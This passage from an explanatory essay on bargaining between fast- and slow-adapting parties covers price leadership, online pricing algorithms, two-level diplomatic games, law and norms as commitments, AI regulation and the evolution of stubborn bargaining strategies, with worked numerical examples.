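Veller and colleagues found much the same in evolving populations that play this game. Whichever species is losing keeps losing until a mutant with the other strategy appears and spreads. If mutants appear in species 1 only a tenth as often as in species 2, species 1 stays behind about ten times as long as species 2 does each time it is losing. When mutations are rare and selection is strong, species 1 is therefore ahead about one eleventh of the time. In the long run, a low mutation rate, long generations, weak selection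 and a small population each put a species at a disadvantage.

The disadvantage of being slow depends on how the slow side changes, though. The replicator equations that Bergstrom and Lachmann used leave out mutation and chance. Under them, two species playing the coin game would cycle through mixed populations forever, and each would win half the time over a full cycle, however much their speeds differed. A slow party is at a disadvantage when it spends long periods on a single strategy that its opponent can beat.

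Commitment itself is not the problem, since a player who commits to tossing its coin every round loses nothing by it, even if the opponent knows. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows more generally that in a two-player game, a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as it would in a Nash equilibrium. Most of the paper's conclusions fail with three or more players.

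Partial commitment can be worse than none even with only two players. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, consider a leader who can rule out some actions in advance but chooses freely among the rest. If the leader commits to one of several non-overlapping intervals, it earns between its Nash and Stackelberg payoffs. Under more general arrangements, it may earn less than in any Nash equilibrium.

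### Letting a rival set its price first

Von Stengel and Zamir's guarantee compares leading with moving simultaneously. It doesn't cover following, which is often better than leading when firms compete on price.

Outputs in the quantity game are strategic substitutes, which means that when one firm produces more, the other wants to produce less. Prices are usually strategic complements, so when one firm cuts its price, the other wants to cut its price too. A price leader therefore gains by setting a higher price, since its rival will then raise its price as well.

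Suppose two firms with no costs sell similar products. The first sells 12 − 2p1 + p2 units, where p1 is its own price and p2 is its rival's, and the rival's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. Each firm's best response is to charge a quarter of the sum of 12 and the other's price, so at the Nash equilibrium both charge 4 and earn 32. If the first firm sets its price first and expects the rival to choose its best response, the first firm's profit is p1(15 − 1.75p1), which is highest at a price of about 4.29.

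| | Leader's price | Follower's price | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Follower gives its best response | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.14 | 33.15 |
| Follower matches the leader's price | 4.29 | 4.29 | 33.06 | 33.06 |

Leading gains a firm only 0.14 because charging 4.29 would cost it 0.16 if its rival stayed at 4. The rival's small price increase then gains the leader 0.31. The follower gets some of the customers whom the leader's higher price drives away and ends up 1.15 better off.

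Esther Gal-Or and other economists described this second-mover advantage in the 1980s. *Endogenous Price Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2001) gives a short proof for identical firms, and the table shows how it works. The follower could match the leader's price, and both would then earn 33.06. It prefers to undercut the leader, so it must earn more than 33.06, and the leader earns less. The leader still earns more than at the Nash equilibrium, because otherwise it would have charged the equilibrium price of 4.

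According to *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010), in a broad class of games between two identical firms, the follower earns either more than the leader, as here, or less than it would if both moved at once, as in the quantity game. So either both firms want to lead or both want to follow.

Van Damme and Hurkens asked which firm would lead on price, using a model that Hamilton and Slutsky proposed in 1990. Each firm either sets its price early or waits, and a firm that waits sees any price its rival has already set. If both wait, they earn 32 each, and either could have earned 32.14 by going early. One of them should therefore lead, but each would prefer the other to do it. Van Damme and Hurkens argue that the firm with lower costs will take the less attractive role of leader, because it gains less from following and so finds waiting riskier.

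However, a firm with a large enough cost advantage does better by leading, as Amir and Stepanova show in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly*. Suppose the rival in the example pays 7.5 to produce each unit, while the first firm still has no costs. The first firm then earns 50.22 by leading and 50.18 by following. It has little to gain by waiting, because its rival sells so little that the rival would barely raise its price even as leader.

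### Online sellers that change prices at different speeds

The same pattern may exist in real markets. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large US online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them only in the early morning, and two changed them only early on Sundays.

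The fastest sellers, A and B, reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after retailer D, which updated weekly, changed the price of a product, A changed its own price for that product 13 per cent more often than usual, and B 34 per cent more often. A and B also charged less for identical products.

| Retailer | Updates prices | Average price compared with A | Estimated profit gain from unequal speeds |
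|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – | 22% |
| B | Within the hour | 7% higher | 6% |
| C | Daily | 10% higher | 11% |
| D | Weekly | 28% higher | 4% |
| E | Weekly | 33% higher | 4% |

To explain these gaps, Brown and MacKay start with a model of two firms that differ only in how quickly they can change prices. The slow firm sets a price for a whole period, and the fast firm can revise its own price partway through. The slow firm knows that its rival would respond quickly to being undercut, so it sets a higher price than it otherwise would, and the fast firm undercuts it slightly. If half the customers arrive after the fast firm has had time to respond, the slow firm charges 1.20 and earns 1.08, while the fast firm charges 1.10 and earns 1.21. If the firms were equally fast, both would charge 1 and earn 1.

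Slowness is therefore worth something in this model, even though a slow firm earns less than its fast rival. If both firms are fast, either would give up as much as 8 per cent of its profit to become slower. Its rival would gain more than it did, but if both stayed fast, each would earn 1. If both are slow, either would pay up to 21 per cent of its profit to become faster. Brown and MacKay conclude that firms have reason to choose different speeds. They don't show that any retailer stayed slow on purpose, and they mention more ordinary explanations, such as old computer systems and the difficulty of reorganising a business around hourly prices.

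The profit gains in the table come from a larger model of all five retailers. Brown and MacKay fitted it to observed prices and to market shares estimated mainly from Google searches, then compared the result with its prediction for simultaneous price-setting. Unequal speeds raised average prices by 5 per cent, at shoppers' expense. Total profits rose by 10 per cent, with gains for every retailer and the largest for the fastest.

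However, speed does not explain most of the largest price gaps in the fitted model. Even with simultaneous pricing, E would charge about 36 per cent more than A, compared with 32 per cent in the fitted version. The gap exists mainly because E has more customers in the model who consider no other online seller. So the high prices at the weekly retailers are weak evidence for a second-mover advantage. The fast retailers' reactions are better evidence, but they only show who follows. Brown and MacKay assumed that the slower retailers take those reactions into account when setting prices, and the profit estimates depend on that assumption.

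### A fast partner that fixes its rule first

The followers so far take the slow side's choice as given and make the best of it. A fast party could instead decide in advance how it will respond. Suppose the fast side in the division game accepts any demand up to 5 and refuses anything higher. If it refuses, both sides get nothing. The slow side's best demand is then 5, because it would get nothing by demanding more. If the fast side refused anything above 4, the slow side would have to settle for 4, and the fast side would get 6.

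The fast side can react at once and still be hard to move, because it changes its demand freely but not its rule. The program in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment worked this way.

Under the rule, the fast side gets nothing in each round in which the slow side demands 6, when it could have had 4 by accommodating. If the slow side takes 100 rounds to change its demand, the fast side gives up 400. It then gets 5 a round instead of 4, so it needs another 400 rounds to break even. If the fast side reconsiders the rule during the first 100 rounds, it will be tempted to drop it. To take the lead back, it must be slower to change its rule than the slow side is to change its demand. The rule earns nothing against a partner who can never demand less than 6.

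Pricing software has both necessary features. Brown and MacKay point out that a retailer's program may change prices many times between updates, which commits the retailer to a rule for a while. In their model, though, a fast firm facing a slow one can do no better than program its best response. The slow firm sets its price without seeing the rule, so a threat in the rule could not influence it.

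The result changes if the slow firm sees the rule first. In the earlier price example, suppose the fast firm publishes a program that charges 5 if the slow firm charges 7, and otherwise gives the product away. Against a free product, the slow firm can earn at most 18, by charging 3. If it charges 7, it sells 3 units and earns 21, so it charges 7. The fast firm sells 9 units and earns 45, compared with 33.15 as an ordinary follower. This works only if the slow firm believes that the program would give the product away, which would earn the fast firm nothing.

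Two firms can also both commit to rules. In Brown and MacKay's example, each firm's program charges 1 plus a third of the other firm's price. Both then charge 1.50 and earn 1.50, the most they could earn by colluding. If either firm replaced its program with a fixed price 0.30 lower, the other firm's price would drop by 0.10, which is enough to make the cut unprofitable. But rules of this kind can sustain almost any pair of prices.

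### Two slow sides

Suppose both parties in the division game are stuck at 6, each has a 1 per cent chance of reconsidering in any round, and the first to do so drops to 4. The deadlock lasts about 50 rounds on average, and each party loses about 250 compared with an equal split, which would have given each of them 5 a round. If one of them instead had a 50 per cent chance of reconsidering, the deadlock would last only about two rounds. The length of a deadlock depends mostly on the faster party, so a slow party needs a fast partner to avoid a long one.

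Being somewhat slower than a slow partner can still be worthwhile, but only in a long relationship. Suppose the partner has a 2 per cent chance of reconsidering in each round. A party with the same chance wins half the time, after an average deadlock of 25 rounds. If it halved its chance to 1 per cent, it would win about two thirds of the time, but the average deadlock would last about 34 rounds. The extra wins make up for the longer delay only if the two deal with each other for more than about 160 rounds.

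Firms that compete on quantity face the same danger, because each wants to lead. Van Damme and Hurkens call the resulting fight a "Stackelberg war". Using the same timing model, they had earlier concluded that the firm with lower costs would win, because committing early is riskier for its higher-cost rival. Two firms that both try to lead on price risk much less. In the price example, if both charge the leader's price of 4.29, each earns 33.06, more than at the Nash equilibrium.

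Two fixed rules can combine to produce bad results even when both react quickly. Brown and MacKay mention a book on Amazon that one seller always priced at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival always charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each pair of updates raised the price by about 27 per cent, and the price reached nearly $24 million.

### When conditions change

A demand that suits one situation may not suit the next. If the amount to divide falls from 10 to 5, a party stuck demanding 6 gets nothing. If the amount rises to 20, a partner who adjusts can take the remaining 14.

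The quantity game shows how much change a leader can tolerate. Let the market price be A − q1 − q2, where q1 and q2 are the two firms' outputs, and suppose A changes from 12 to a new value. The slow firm keeps its output at 6, while its rival chooses the best response to that output at the new A. The slow firm then earns 3(A − 6), as long as A is at least 6. At the new Nash equilibrium, it would earn A²/9. Staying at 6 earns more than this only if A is between 9 and 18.

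Regular ups and downs also reduce the value of leading. Suppose A is equally likely to be 12 − d or 12 + d in each round, where d is no more than 6. A leader fixed at 6 averages 18, because its good and bad rounds cancel out. If both firms could adjust to every change, each would average 16 + d²/9, which is more than 18 once d exceeds about 4.2. A follower facing the fixed leader can expand in good rounds and cut back in bad ones, so it averages 9 + d²/4, which equals the leader's 18 when d = 6.

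A leader that does track the market may reveal what it knows. In Gal-Or (1987), *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, two firms choose quantities when demand is uncertain, and each has some private information about it. A leader that expects strong demand wants to produce a lot, but doing so would encourage the follower to expand too. So it produces less to make demand look weaker. The follower can still infer what the leader knows, and it earns more than the leader under a wide range of conditions, even though a quantity leader normally has the advantage.

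The changing conditions a species faces include its enemies. Veller and colleagues describe how immunity in a host favours parasites that can overcome it, which in turn favours new forms of immunity. A tree's long generations may help it gain more from the ants that defend it, but they also slow its response to disease, because its generation time is the same in both relationships.

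## Whether law and institutions make people hard to move

A society can be hard to move even if its people adapt easily. A worker who badly needs a job might accept almost any wage, but an employer who knows this still has to pay the legal minimum. Rules like this could make people the slower side in dealings with partners who adjust quickly, including companies that build AI systems. Whether the rules have this effect depends on who can change them, how quickly, and what happens where no rule applies.

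### Terms that nobody can sign away

Suppose a job creates 10 to divide between an employer and a worker, and the worker would take 4 rather than go without. If the law lets anyone who received less than 6 claim the difference in court, the employer gains nothing by hiring her at 4, so its best response is to pay 6 and keep 4. This works only if she can't give up the claim, because otherwise the employer would hire only people who signed it away, and she would be back at 4. Schelling's buyer had the same weakness, because the seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet.

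The rule also prevents some deals that both sides want. If the job creates only 5, no employer will pay 6 for it, and the worker gets nothing.

Constitutions similarly limit what governments can concede. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 states can block a change. A foreign government that asks the United States to ban a newspaper gains little by offering more in return, because neither the president nor Congress has the power to agree. Governments also limit their own concessions in particular negotiations, by giving a negotiator binding instructions or requiring a parliament to approve any agreement.

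### A parliament that rejects anything under 6

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each has to get the result accepted at home. He calls this acceptance ratification, in a broad sense that would count it as failed if, for example, a government agreed an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the country's trade unions refused to cooperate. A country's win-set is the set of deals that would be ratified. The people at home can only accept or reject a deal, since any amendment reopens the talks.

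Suppose two countries have 10 to divide, and each would reject any share below 2. The first country's share can be anything from 2 to 8, and without further constraints they settle on 5 each. Now suppose the first country's parliament must approve the deal, and each member has a minimum share they would accept, with these minimums spread evenly from 2 to 8.

| Votes needed in the first country's parliament | Smallest share that passes | Most the second country can get |
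|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | 5 |
| Two thirds | 6 | 4 |
| All | 8 | 2 |

Suppose two countries are dividing 10, and under a two-thirds rule the first country's parliament rejects any share below 6. The second country's best response is to accept 4, just as it would be against a partner who could only demand 6. Under a unanimity rule, the first country's parliament would reject any share below 8, leaving the second country with 2. But if the second country also had a parliament, which rejected any share below 3, the unanimity rule would leave no deal that both could ratify. Putnam makes the same point with a diagram in which a country gains by shrinking its win-set (the set of deals it could ratify at home) once, then causes deadlock by shrinking it again.

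American negotiators have used the two-thirds rule for treaties as bargaining power. During the talks over the Panama Canal, the US secretary of state repeatedly reminded Panama that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The warning was accurate, and in 1978 the Senate approved each of the two canal treaties with 68 votes.

Any negotiator can warn that parliament limits what they can accept, and not every such warning is accurate. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called it "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". He notes that the other side may therefore insist that a negotiator secure some room for manoeuvre at home before the talks begin.

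Doubt about what a parliament will accept can ruin deals even if everyone bargains sensibly. Suppose two countries are dividing 10, and the second thinks the first parliament's minimum is equally likely to be 4, 6 or 8. An offer of 4 would be accepted a third of the time and leave the second country with 6, for an average of 2. An offer of 6 would be accepted two thirds of the time and leave it with 4, for an average of 2.67. An offer of 8 would always be accepted but leave it with only 2. So it offers 6, and the parliament rejects the deal a third of the time. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the negotiator meant to keep the promise and couldn't. He thinks the American separation of powers strengthens US negotiators but also makes other countries warier of dealing with them.

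The size of a win-set depends on how much people at home would lose without a deal. Those who would lose little can reject more of the possible deals. Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries to reach fewer agreements and drive harder bargains in those they do reach.

A country is also easier to move when its voters disagree about which deal they want. Suppose there are two possible deals, A and B. 45 per cent of voters prefer A to no deal and no deal to B, and another 45 per cent prefer B to no deal and no deal to A. The remaining 10 per cent like B best but would accept A. Either deal would then pass with 55 per cent, so the other country can choose whichever suits it. If 90 per cent held the first view, only A would pass.

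Some members of a government may want outsiders to press it to change policy. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output. He seemed reluctant in public to the end, but Putnam's research suggests that he privately favoured the stimulus and needed foreign pressure to get it past opponents at home.

Binding instructions to negotiators can do more harm than a ratification vote after the talks, since they may exclude deals that both sides would have ratified. The risk grows with the number of issues. In the American preparations for the Law of the Sea talks, the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Department of the Interior about mining the seabed. Putnam writes that if each department can fix the country's position on its own issue, the package is almost certain to be unacceptable abroad.

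In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys points out that a small win-set doesn't obviously help a negotiator, because it can rule out good deals as well as bad ones. He also questions an assumption that most later models took from Putnam, that a parliament compares a deal only with having no deal. On that assumption, a parliament that would lose heavily without a deal approves anything, so its vote gives the negotiator no leverage. But a rejected deal often leads to new talks. In Humphreys's model, bargaining continues after a rejection, so a parliament can turn down an acceptable deal because it expects a better one. The need for its approval then consistently helps the negotiator, except in extreme cases where the negotiators are very impatient and what they are dividing is hard to divide. A society that badly wants an agreement might therefore still gain from a ratification rule, provided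 that its partner is willing to resume talks.

### Do constrained governments get better deals?

Political scientists use the name "Schelling conjecture" for the claim that constraints at home help a negotiator. To test it, they need a prediction of what would happen without the constraint. Many use the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. In the example without the parliament, the first country's share a maximises (a − 2)(8 − a), so a = 5. If the parliament's minimum of 6 only rules out lower shares, the predicted share rises to 6. If the minimum also replaces 2 as the share below which the government would walk away, a maximises (a − 6)(8 − a), so a = 7.

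Bailer and Schneider (2006), in *Nash versus Schelling?*, built constraints into a version of this model with many governments and compared its predictions with actual European Union decisions. These two-level models did not predict much better than the standard one. The most accurate combined institutional and ideological constraints. Those that relied on ideology alone, or on whether governments had made threats, predicted rather poorly.

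One of their cases shows how a constrained government can get part of what it wants. In 1999 Belgium, France and the Netherlands opposed a plan to allow vegetable fats other than cocoa in chocolate. Chocolate makers at home were pressing the Belgian and French ministers, and the two countries delayed the directive for many years. The final version nevertheless allowed up to six vegetable fats throughout the EU, as long as they came from developing countries.

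*Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) compared several models on 66 legislative proposals, using experts' accounts of what each government wanted. The model that predicted best took into account how much each government cared about the issue. Domestic constraints were not a particularly important bargaining resource. But the article also reports that earlier research on treaty negotiations mostly found that governments facing opposition at home did better than governments that did not.

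Voting rules may explain much of the difference. An EU treaty needs ratification in every member state, so one stubborn parliament can stop it. Most ordinary EU laws need only a qualified majority. If 10 governments out of 15 are enough, they can outvote the one whose parliament refuses to compromise. Schneider and colleagues also note that a small difference in constraints can decide a negotiation between two parties, but when there are many parties, some governments benefit from other governments' constraints.

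The weak result for ordinary laws may also reflect how Schneider and colleagues measured constraint. They counted a government as constrained if it faced a powerful parliamentary committee on EU affairs. In most European countries the government comes from the parliamentary majority, so such a committee may want much the same things as the minister it oversees.

IMF loans offer a test closer to a two-party bargain. The IMF often lends on condition that a country reform its labour market, for example by making it easier to dismiss workers. *International negotiations and domestic politics* (Caraway, Rickard and Anner) studied loan programmes from 1980 to 2000 and found that democracies with stronger organised labour received less intrusive labour conditions. *International negotiations in the shadow of national elections* (Rickard and Caraway, 2014) found that these conditions were also milder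 in loans negotiated within six months before a democratic election, and grew stricter the further away the election was.

The election result is the more informative of the two here because an election constrains a government only temporarily. Borrowers got milder conditions before elections even though the IMF could often have waited a few months for a less nervous government, and a country in financial crisis usually has more reason to hurry than its lender. But governments have some choice about when they ask for a loan, and those that expect harsh terms may wait until after the vote, so the milder conditions could partly reflect which governments asked before it. The IMF may also have gone easy on some countries because it feared that strict conditions would bring down the government and the loan programme with it. This would still be a kind of leverage, but it would come more from the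 borrower's fragility than from any rule.

### Slow norms and faster laws

In all these cases the constraint lasted longer than the negotiation. A society that deals with the same partner for decades needs constraints that last much longer, and law may not be the best source of them. Roland (2004), in *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions*, sorts institutions by how they change. Social norms usually change slowly and continuously, because nobody has the authority to change them by decision. Political institutions can change almost overnight. Legal systems fall in between, although a legislature can change any single law very quickly.

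Roland's classification nearly reverses the idea that people are adaptable while their laws are rigid. His evidence is historical, and he allows for exceptions such as tolerance of smoking, which changed fast. His subject is economic growth, so he doesn't ask who gains from moving slowly. But his classification suggests a trade-off. Legislators can write a favourable demand into law, but later legislators can repeal it. A norm is harder to drop, but nobody chose it with a particular partner in mind, so it may be unfavourable.

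Law and norms also depend on each other. Roland notes that a law can be enforced only if people accept it as legitimate. If most workers and employers thought a minimum wage of 6 was absurd, many would agree on 4, paid in cash. He also compares slow changes in norms to pressure along a fault line, which builds up for years until institutions shift all at once. He expects the longest waits and the most abrupt shifts where a few people hold most of the power. A partner who judges a government by its recent behaviour could therefore mistake it for immovable shortly before it changes.

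Groups can also be slow to adapt because their members remember many past bargains. In the economist Peyton Young's 1993 model, members of two groups choose their demands by looking at a sample of past bargains, and occasionally make a demand by mistake. Suppose the only possible demands in the division game are 4 and 6, and one group has come to demand 6 and the other 4. A member of the first group gives way if more than a third of the other group's demands in her sample are 6s, since demanding 6 would then earn her less than 4 on average. If members of the other group demand 6 by mistake 5 per cent of the time, the chance that she sees enough mistakes to give way is about 1 in 450 when she looks at six past bargains, and about 1 in 5,400 when she looks at twelve.

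Over a very long time, the group with the shorter memory gets less. O'Connor treats this as another form of the cultural Red King effect. Young proved that as the gaps between possible demands shrink, the most stable division approaches a Nash bargaining solution in which each group's weight depends on the length of its memory. If people care only about the amount they receive, a group that remembers 20 bargains would get two thirds of the total when bargaining with a group that remembers 10.

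The economist Edoardo Gallo found a similar effect in a model where people learn about past bargains from those they know. Better-connected groups see more bargains and react less to a few odd ones, so they get a larger share. Gallo also ran an experiment in which two networked groups played the division game, and the groups with fewer connections did worse on average. Trade unions, professional bodies and published court decisions might also make people react less to a few odd bargains.

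Two features of these models weaken their support for the idea that society protects its adaptable members. First, when memories differ within a group, the member with the shortest memory determines the group's share. A population of mostly steady people would therefore get a smaller share because of its least steady members, unless a rule stopped those members from making concessions. Second, the models don't require people to have the longer memory. A company whose software records all its deals could draw on a far larger sample than any of its customers, so in this respect it might be the steadier side.

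### Rules that AI developers have to build around

Suppose the law requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis. A company that sells diagnostic software can change its product every week, but it can't change the law that quickly. Its best response is to design for a doctor who has to sign, perhaps by showing the part of the scan behind each conclusion. A rule that made the seller liable for wrong diagnoses would work in a similar way. The company could try hundreds of designs, but each would have to be worth selling even though the hospital must employ doctors or the company must pay for its mistakes.

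Legislators who revise such a rule every few years also have the advantage of seeing its effects after companies have adapted to it. In learning theory, a slow party needs this information to find the leader's strategy by trial and error. Legislators still have to measure the right effects, and lobbyists will try to influence which ones they choose.

A company can also comply with a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. If software produces 200 reports for one doctor in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each and may end up signing whatever appears. The company still meets the legal requirement for a signature, but the patient no longer gets an independent judgement. In the division game, this is like a formal demand that stays at 6 while the patient receives something closer to 4.

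Whether a rule already exists matters even more. Suppose a new use of AI creates 10 units of value a year for a developer and its users together, and the legislature takes five years to respond to anything. If an existing law guarantees the users 6 a year, the delay protects them, and they receive 30 over the five years. If no law applies, the same delay leaves the developer free to set the terms. It can offer users 2 a year and keep 8. They accept because 2 is better than nothing, and they receive 10 over the five years. By then the developer has customers and investors who depend on the arrangement, which makes a law harder to write.

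The effect of slow law depends on what the law permits by default. A company generally can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so a slow regulator keeps the medicine off the market. Most software needs no such approval, so slow law probably favours developers for much of what AI systems do.

Legislators may change even rules they have already passed. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect six days before that deadline, postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Companies had lobbied for a delay, though the technical standards for compliance were also late.

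The postponement weakens the case that law works as a commitment. Holding out against a fixed demand normally hurts, because there is no deal in the meantime. But a company that put off preparing for the high-risk duties lost little, since the duties did not yet apply, while companies that prepared early spent money sooner than they needed to. More of them may wait next time. The episode doesn't show that duties already in force are equally easy to change, and the Omnibus also tightened the law in one respect by adding a ban on AI apps that produce fake nude images of people, which began to apply in December 2026.

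People's habits can change faster than laws. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) tracked words such as "delves" that suddenly became common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024. Speech seems to have changed too. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers in recorded talks more often used words that it favours.

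These studies show that people can change how they write and talk within a year or two without any law requiring or forbidding it, but they don't show people accepting a worse share. A scientist who lets a model polish an abstract probably saves time, and someone who picks up the word "delve" loses nothing. A change counts as accommodation in the sense used here only if people would rather not accept it, as with a longer wait to reach a human being at their bank. The law mostly doesn't cover conventions of that sort, and each customer deals with them individually.

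AI systems also may not be the side that adapts faster. A model's parameters typically stay the same between releases, although it can respond to what a user tells it in a conversation. A daily user may adjust to its quirks dozens of times before the developer changes anything, so between releases the model may be the party that doesn't move.

Little direct evidence exists on how these forces balance. The tests of two-level games involve governments and international organisations, and the experiments that paired people with programs did not give the people a rule they could not waive. A better test would follow one AI product across several countries, some with a binding rule on consent or human sign-off and some without. Researchers could then check whether users got better terms where the rule applied, or whether the developer withdrew the product or complied only formally. The study would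 also have to run long enough to show whether the rule lasted.

Dependence on AI services could weaken rules over time even if developers never lobbied against them. By Putnam's reasoning, the people who lose least from having no deal can reject the most offers. A hospital that still employs enough radiologists can refuse a diagnostic system offered on poor terms. If it stops training them, refusing ten years later would mean turning patients away. Fewer people might then be willing to enforce the law against a supplier, even if the law had not changed.

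### Drivers who log off together

People can sometimes lead a fast algorithm without any law, by acting first and anticipating its response. Ride-hailing software adjusts fares to supply and demand, so a sudden shortage of drivers triggers higher "surge" fares. Zrnic and colleagues cite research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed that drivers occasionally arranged to log off in large numbers, waited for fares to rise, and then came back to work.

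Suppose each driver normally earns 20 an hour, and fares rise by half after the drivers have been offline for 15 minutes. Logging off costs each of them 5. When they return they earn 30 an hour, 10 more than usual, so they gain overall if the higher fares last more than half an hour. If the software cut fares as soon as the drivers came back, they would earn almost nothing extra. The tactic depends on software that raises fares quickly and lowers them more slowly. The drivers are therefore more like the player who kept changing output to exploit a predictable program than like a firm that settles on a leader's output and stays there.

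A mass log-off also depends on other drivers, because anyone who stays online keeps earning and gets the surge fare as well. A statutory minimum fare would avoid this problem, because no driver could undercut it by staying at work. A drivers' union might also solve it if members had to follow a vote.

The company could also change its rule, for example by raising fares only after supply had been low for an hour. Each driver would then give up 20 instead of 5, and the surge would have to last more than two hours to repay them. The drivers have an advantage over pricing software that changes fares within minutes, but only until the company changes the software.

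## Whether competition favours stubborn agents

If agents that never give way earn more than others, and successful agents attract imitators or leave more offspring, stubbornness will spread without anyone planning it. But as it spreads, stubborn agents will meet each other more often, and two of them can't make a deal.

### Why stubbornness stops at 20 per cent

Let the members of a large population meet in random pairs to play the division game. Stubborn agents demand 6 whatever their partner does. Responsive agents recognise what kind of partner they have and give the best response, so they demand 4 when they meet a stubborn agent and 5 when they meet each other. If a share p of the population is stubborn, the average payoffs are

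stubborn: 6(1 − p)

responsive: 4p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − p

The first stubborn agent earns 6 while everyone else earns about 5, so its strategy spreads until the stubborn share, p, reaches 0.2. If the share rises any further, stubborn agents earn less than responsive ones and their numbers fall again. At p = 0.2 everyone earns 4.8, which is 0.2 less than if there had never been any stubborn agents. The loss comes from the 4 per cent of meetings in which two stubborn agents waste the whole 10.

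A deadlock between two slow agents eventually ends, unlike one between two stubborn agents. Suppose two slow agents lose a fraction w of their relationship to deadlock and average 5 a round over the rest, while a responsive partner gives way to a slow one at once. The share of slow agents then settles at 0.2/w, or at 100 per cent if w is 0.2 or less.

| Part of the relationship two slow agents lose | Slow share of the population | Everyone earns |
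|---|---|---|
| All of it | 20% | 4.8 |
| Half | 40% | 4.6 |
| A quarter | 80% | 4.2 |
| A tenth | 100% | 4.5 |

Shorter deadlocks can leave everyone worse off, because they let slowness spread further before it stops paying.

### Agents that insist on half

The 20 per cent limit holds only if nobody can demand more than 6. In a population that has settled at that limit, a newcomer that always demands 9 gets it from the responsive 80 per cent and averages 7.2, so it replaces the agents that demand 6. An agent that demands all 10 earns even more if responsive partners concede it. In a population of only such agents and responsive ones, the agents that demand 10 always earn twice as much as the responsive ones, and they spread until nobody earns anything.

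Agents that stubbornly demand 5 can prevent this. These fair agents get 5 from each other and from responsive agents, and nothing from anyone greedier. In a population of only fair and responsive agents, everyone earns 5. A newcomer that demands a larger amount d gets it only from responsive partners, so it can spread only if they make up more than 5/d of the population. That threshold is five sixths for a demand of 6 and half for a demand of 10. If over half the population is fair, no greedier demand can spread.

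Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, concluded that evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, but that the only outcome is an equal split. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, explain that the stable states in his analysis are those in which more than half the agents stubbornly demand half and the rest are responsive.

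However, nothing keeps the fair agents in the majority. As long as nobody is greedy, fair and responsive agents earn the same, so their shares of the population can drift. Occasional greedy agents help the responsive ones, who get 4 from a partner demanding 6, while a fair agent gets nothing from that partner.

Dawid and Dermietzel simulated this with 100 agents over 50,000 periods. Agents could use any of eleven fixed demands, from nothing to the whole amount, or the responsive strategy. Every 50 periods they copied one another, favouring strategies that had earned more, though 1 per cent of the time an agent picked a strategy at random instead. The equal split emerged quickly and lasted when the responsive strategy was left out. When it was included, agents in a typical run kept to the equal split until about period 25,000. By then responsive agents had become common, and a few agents that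 demanded everything spread rapidly at their expense. Once the responsive agents had gone, those demanding everything had nobody left to exploit, and almost every bargain failed. Fair agents took nearly 10,000 periods to take over again.

These collapses can greatly reduce average payoffs. In one set of runs, each agent copied the most successful of five others chosen at random. On a scale where an equal split gives each party 5, agents averaged 2.97. When they copied the most successful agent in the whole population, the average rose to 4.6, because the equal split returned much sooner after each collapse. Ellingsen's result is correct about which states resist a few newcomers, but it doesn't guarantee that a population subject to constant small disturbances will stay in one of those states.

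### When the amount varies

Ellingsen also found that responsive behaviour appears in equilibrium if the size of the prize is uncertain enough. A variant of the division game suggests why. Suppose the amount is equally likely to be 6 or 14. Stubborn agents must fix their demand without knowing the amount, while responsive agents can see it. Two fair agents who each demand 5 reach a deal only when the amount is 14, so they average 2.5. Responsive agents average 5, whether they meet fair agents or each other, so they replace the fair agents.

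Uncertainty lets responsive agents survive, which again gives greedy agents partners to exploit. A greedy agent that always demands 6 gets it from every responsive partner, who is left with nothing when the amount is 6 and with 8 when it is 14. Two greedy agents fail to agree on the smaller amount and get 6 each from the larger, an average of 3. The population settles at half greedy and half responsive agents. Everyone then earns 4.5 on average, and one meeting in eight ends without a deal. No other fixed demand would earn as much in this population.

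### Preferences that work like a commitment

Agents can gain a similar advantage without being stubborn if their preferences differ from their real payoffs, for example because they are overconfident or care about their rival's success. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) studied such agents in *What to maximize if you must*. The agents always do what seems best to them, and those with higher real payoffs become more common. The paper proves that in almost every game where choices are a matter of degree, and for almost every kind of distortion, some amount of distortion raises an agent's real payoff. Selection therefore doesn't lead to a population of agents who simply maximise their real payoffs.

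In the quantity game, suppose a firm believes the price will be 0.3 higher than it really will be. It produces 4.2 instead of 4, and its rival, who knows about the mistake, cuts output to 3.9. If the rival had stayed at 4, the mistake would have reduced the firm's profit from 16 to 15.96. Because the rival cuts output, the profit rises to 16.38. As in Day and McLeod's formula, the gain from the rival's response outweighs the small direct loss. A firm that overestimated the price by 3 would produce 6 and earn 18, the same as a Stackelberg leader.

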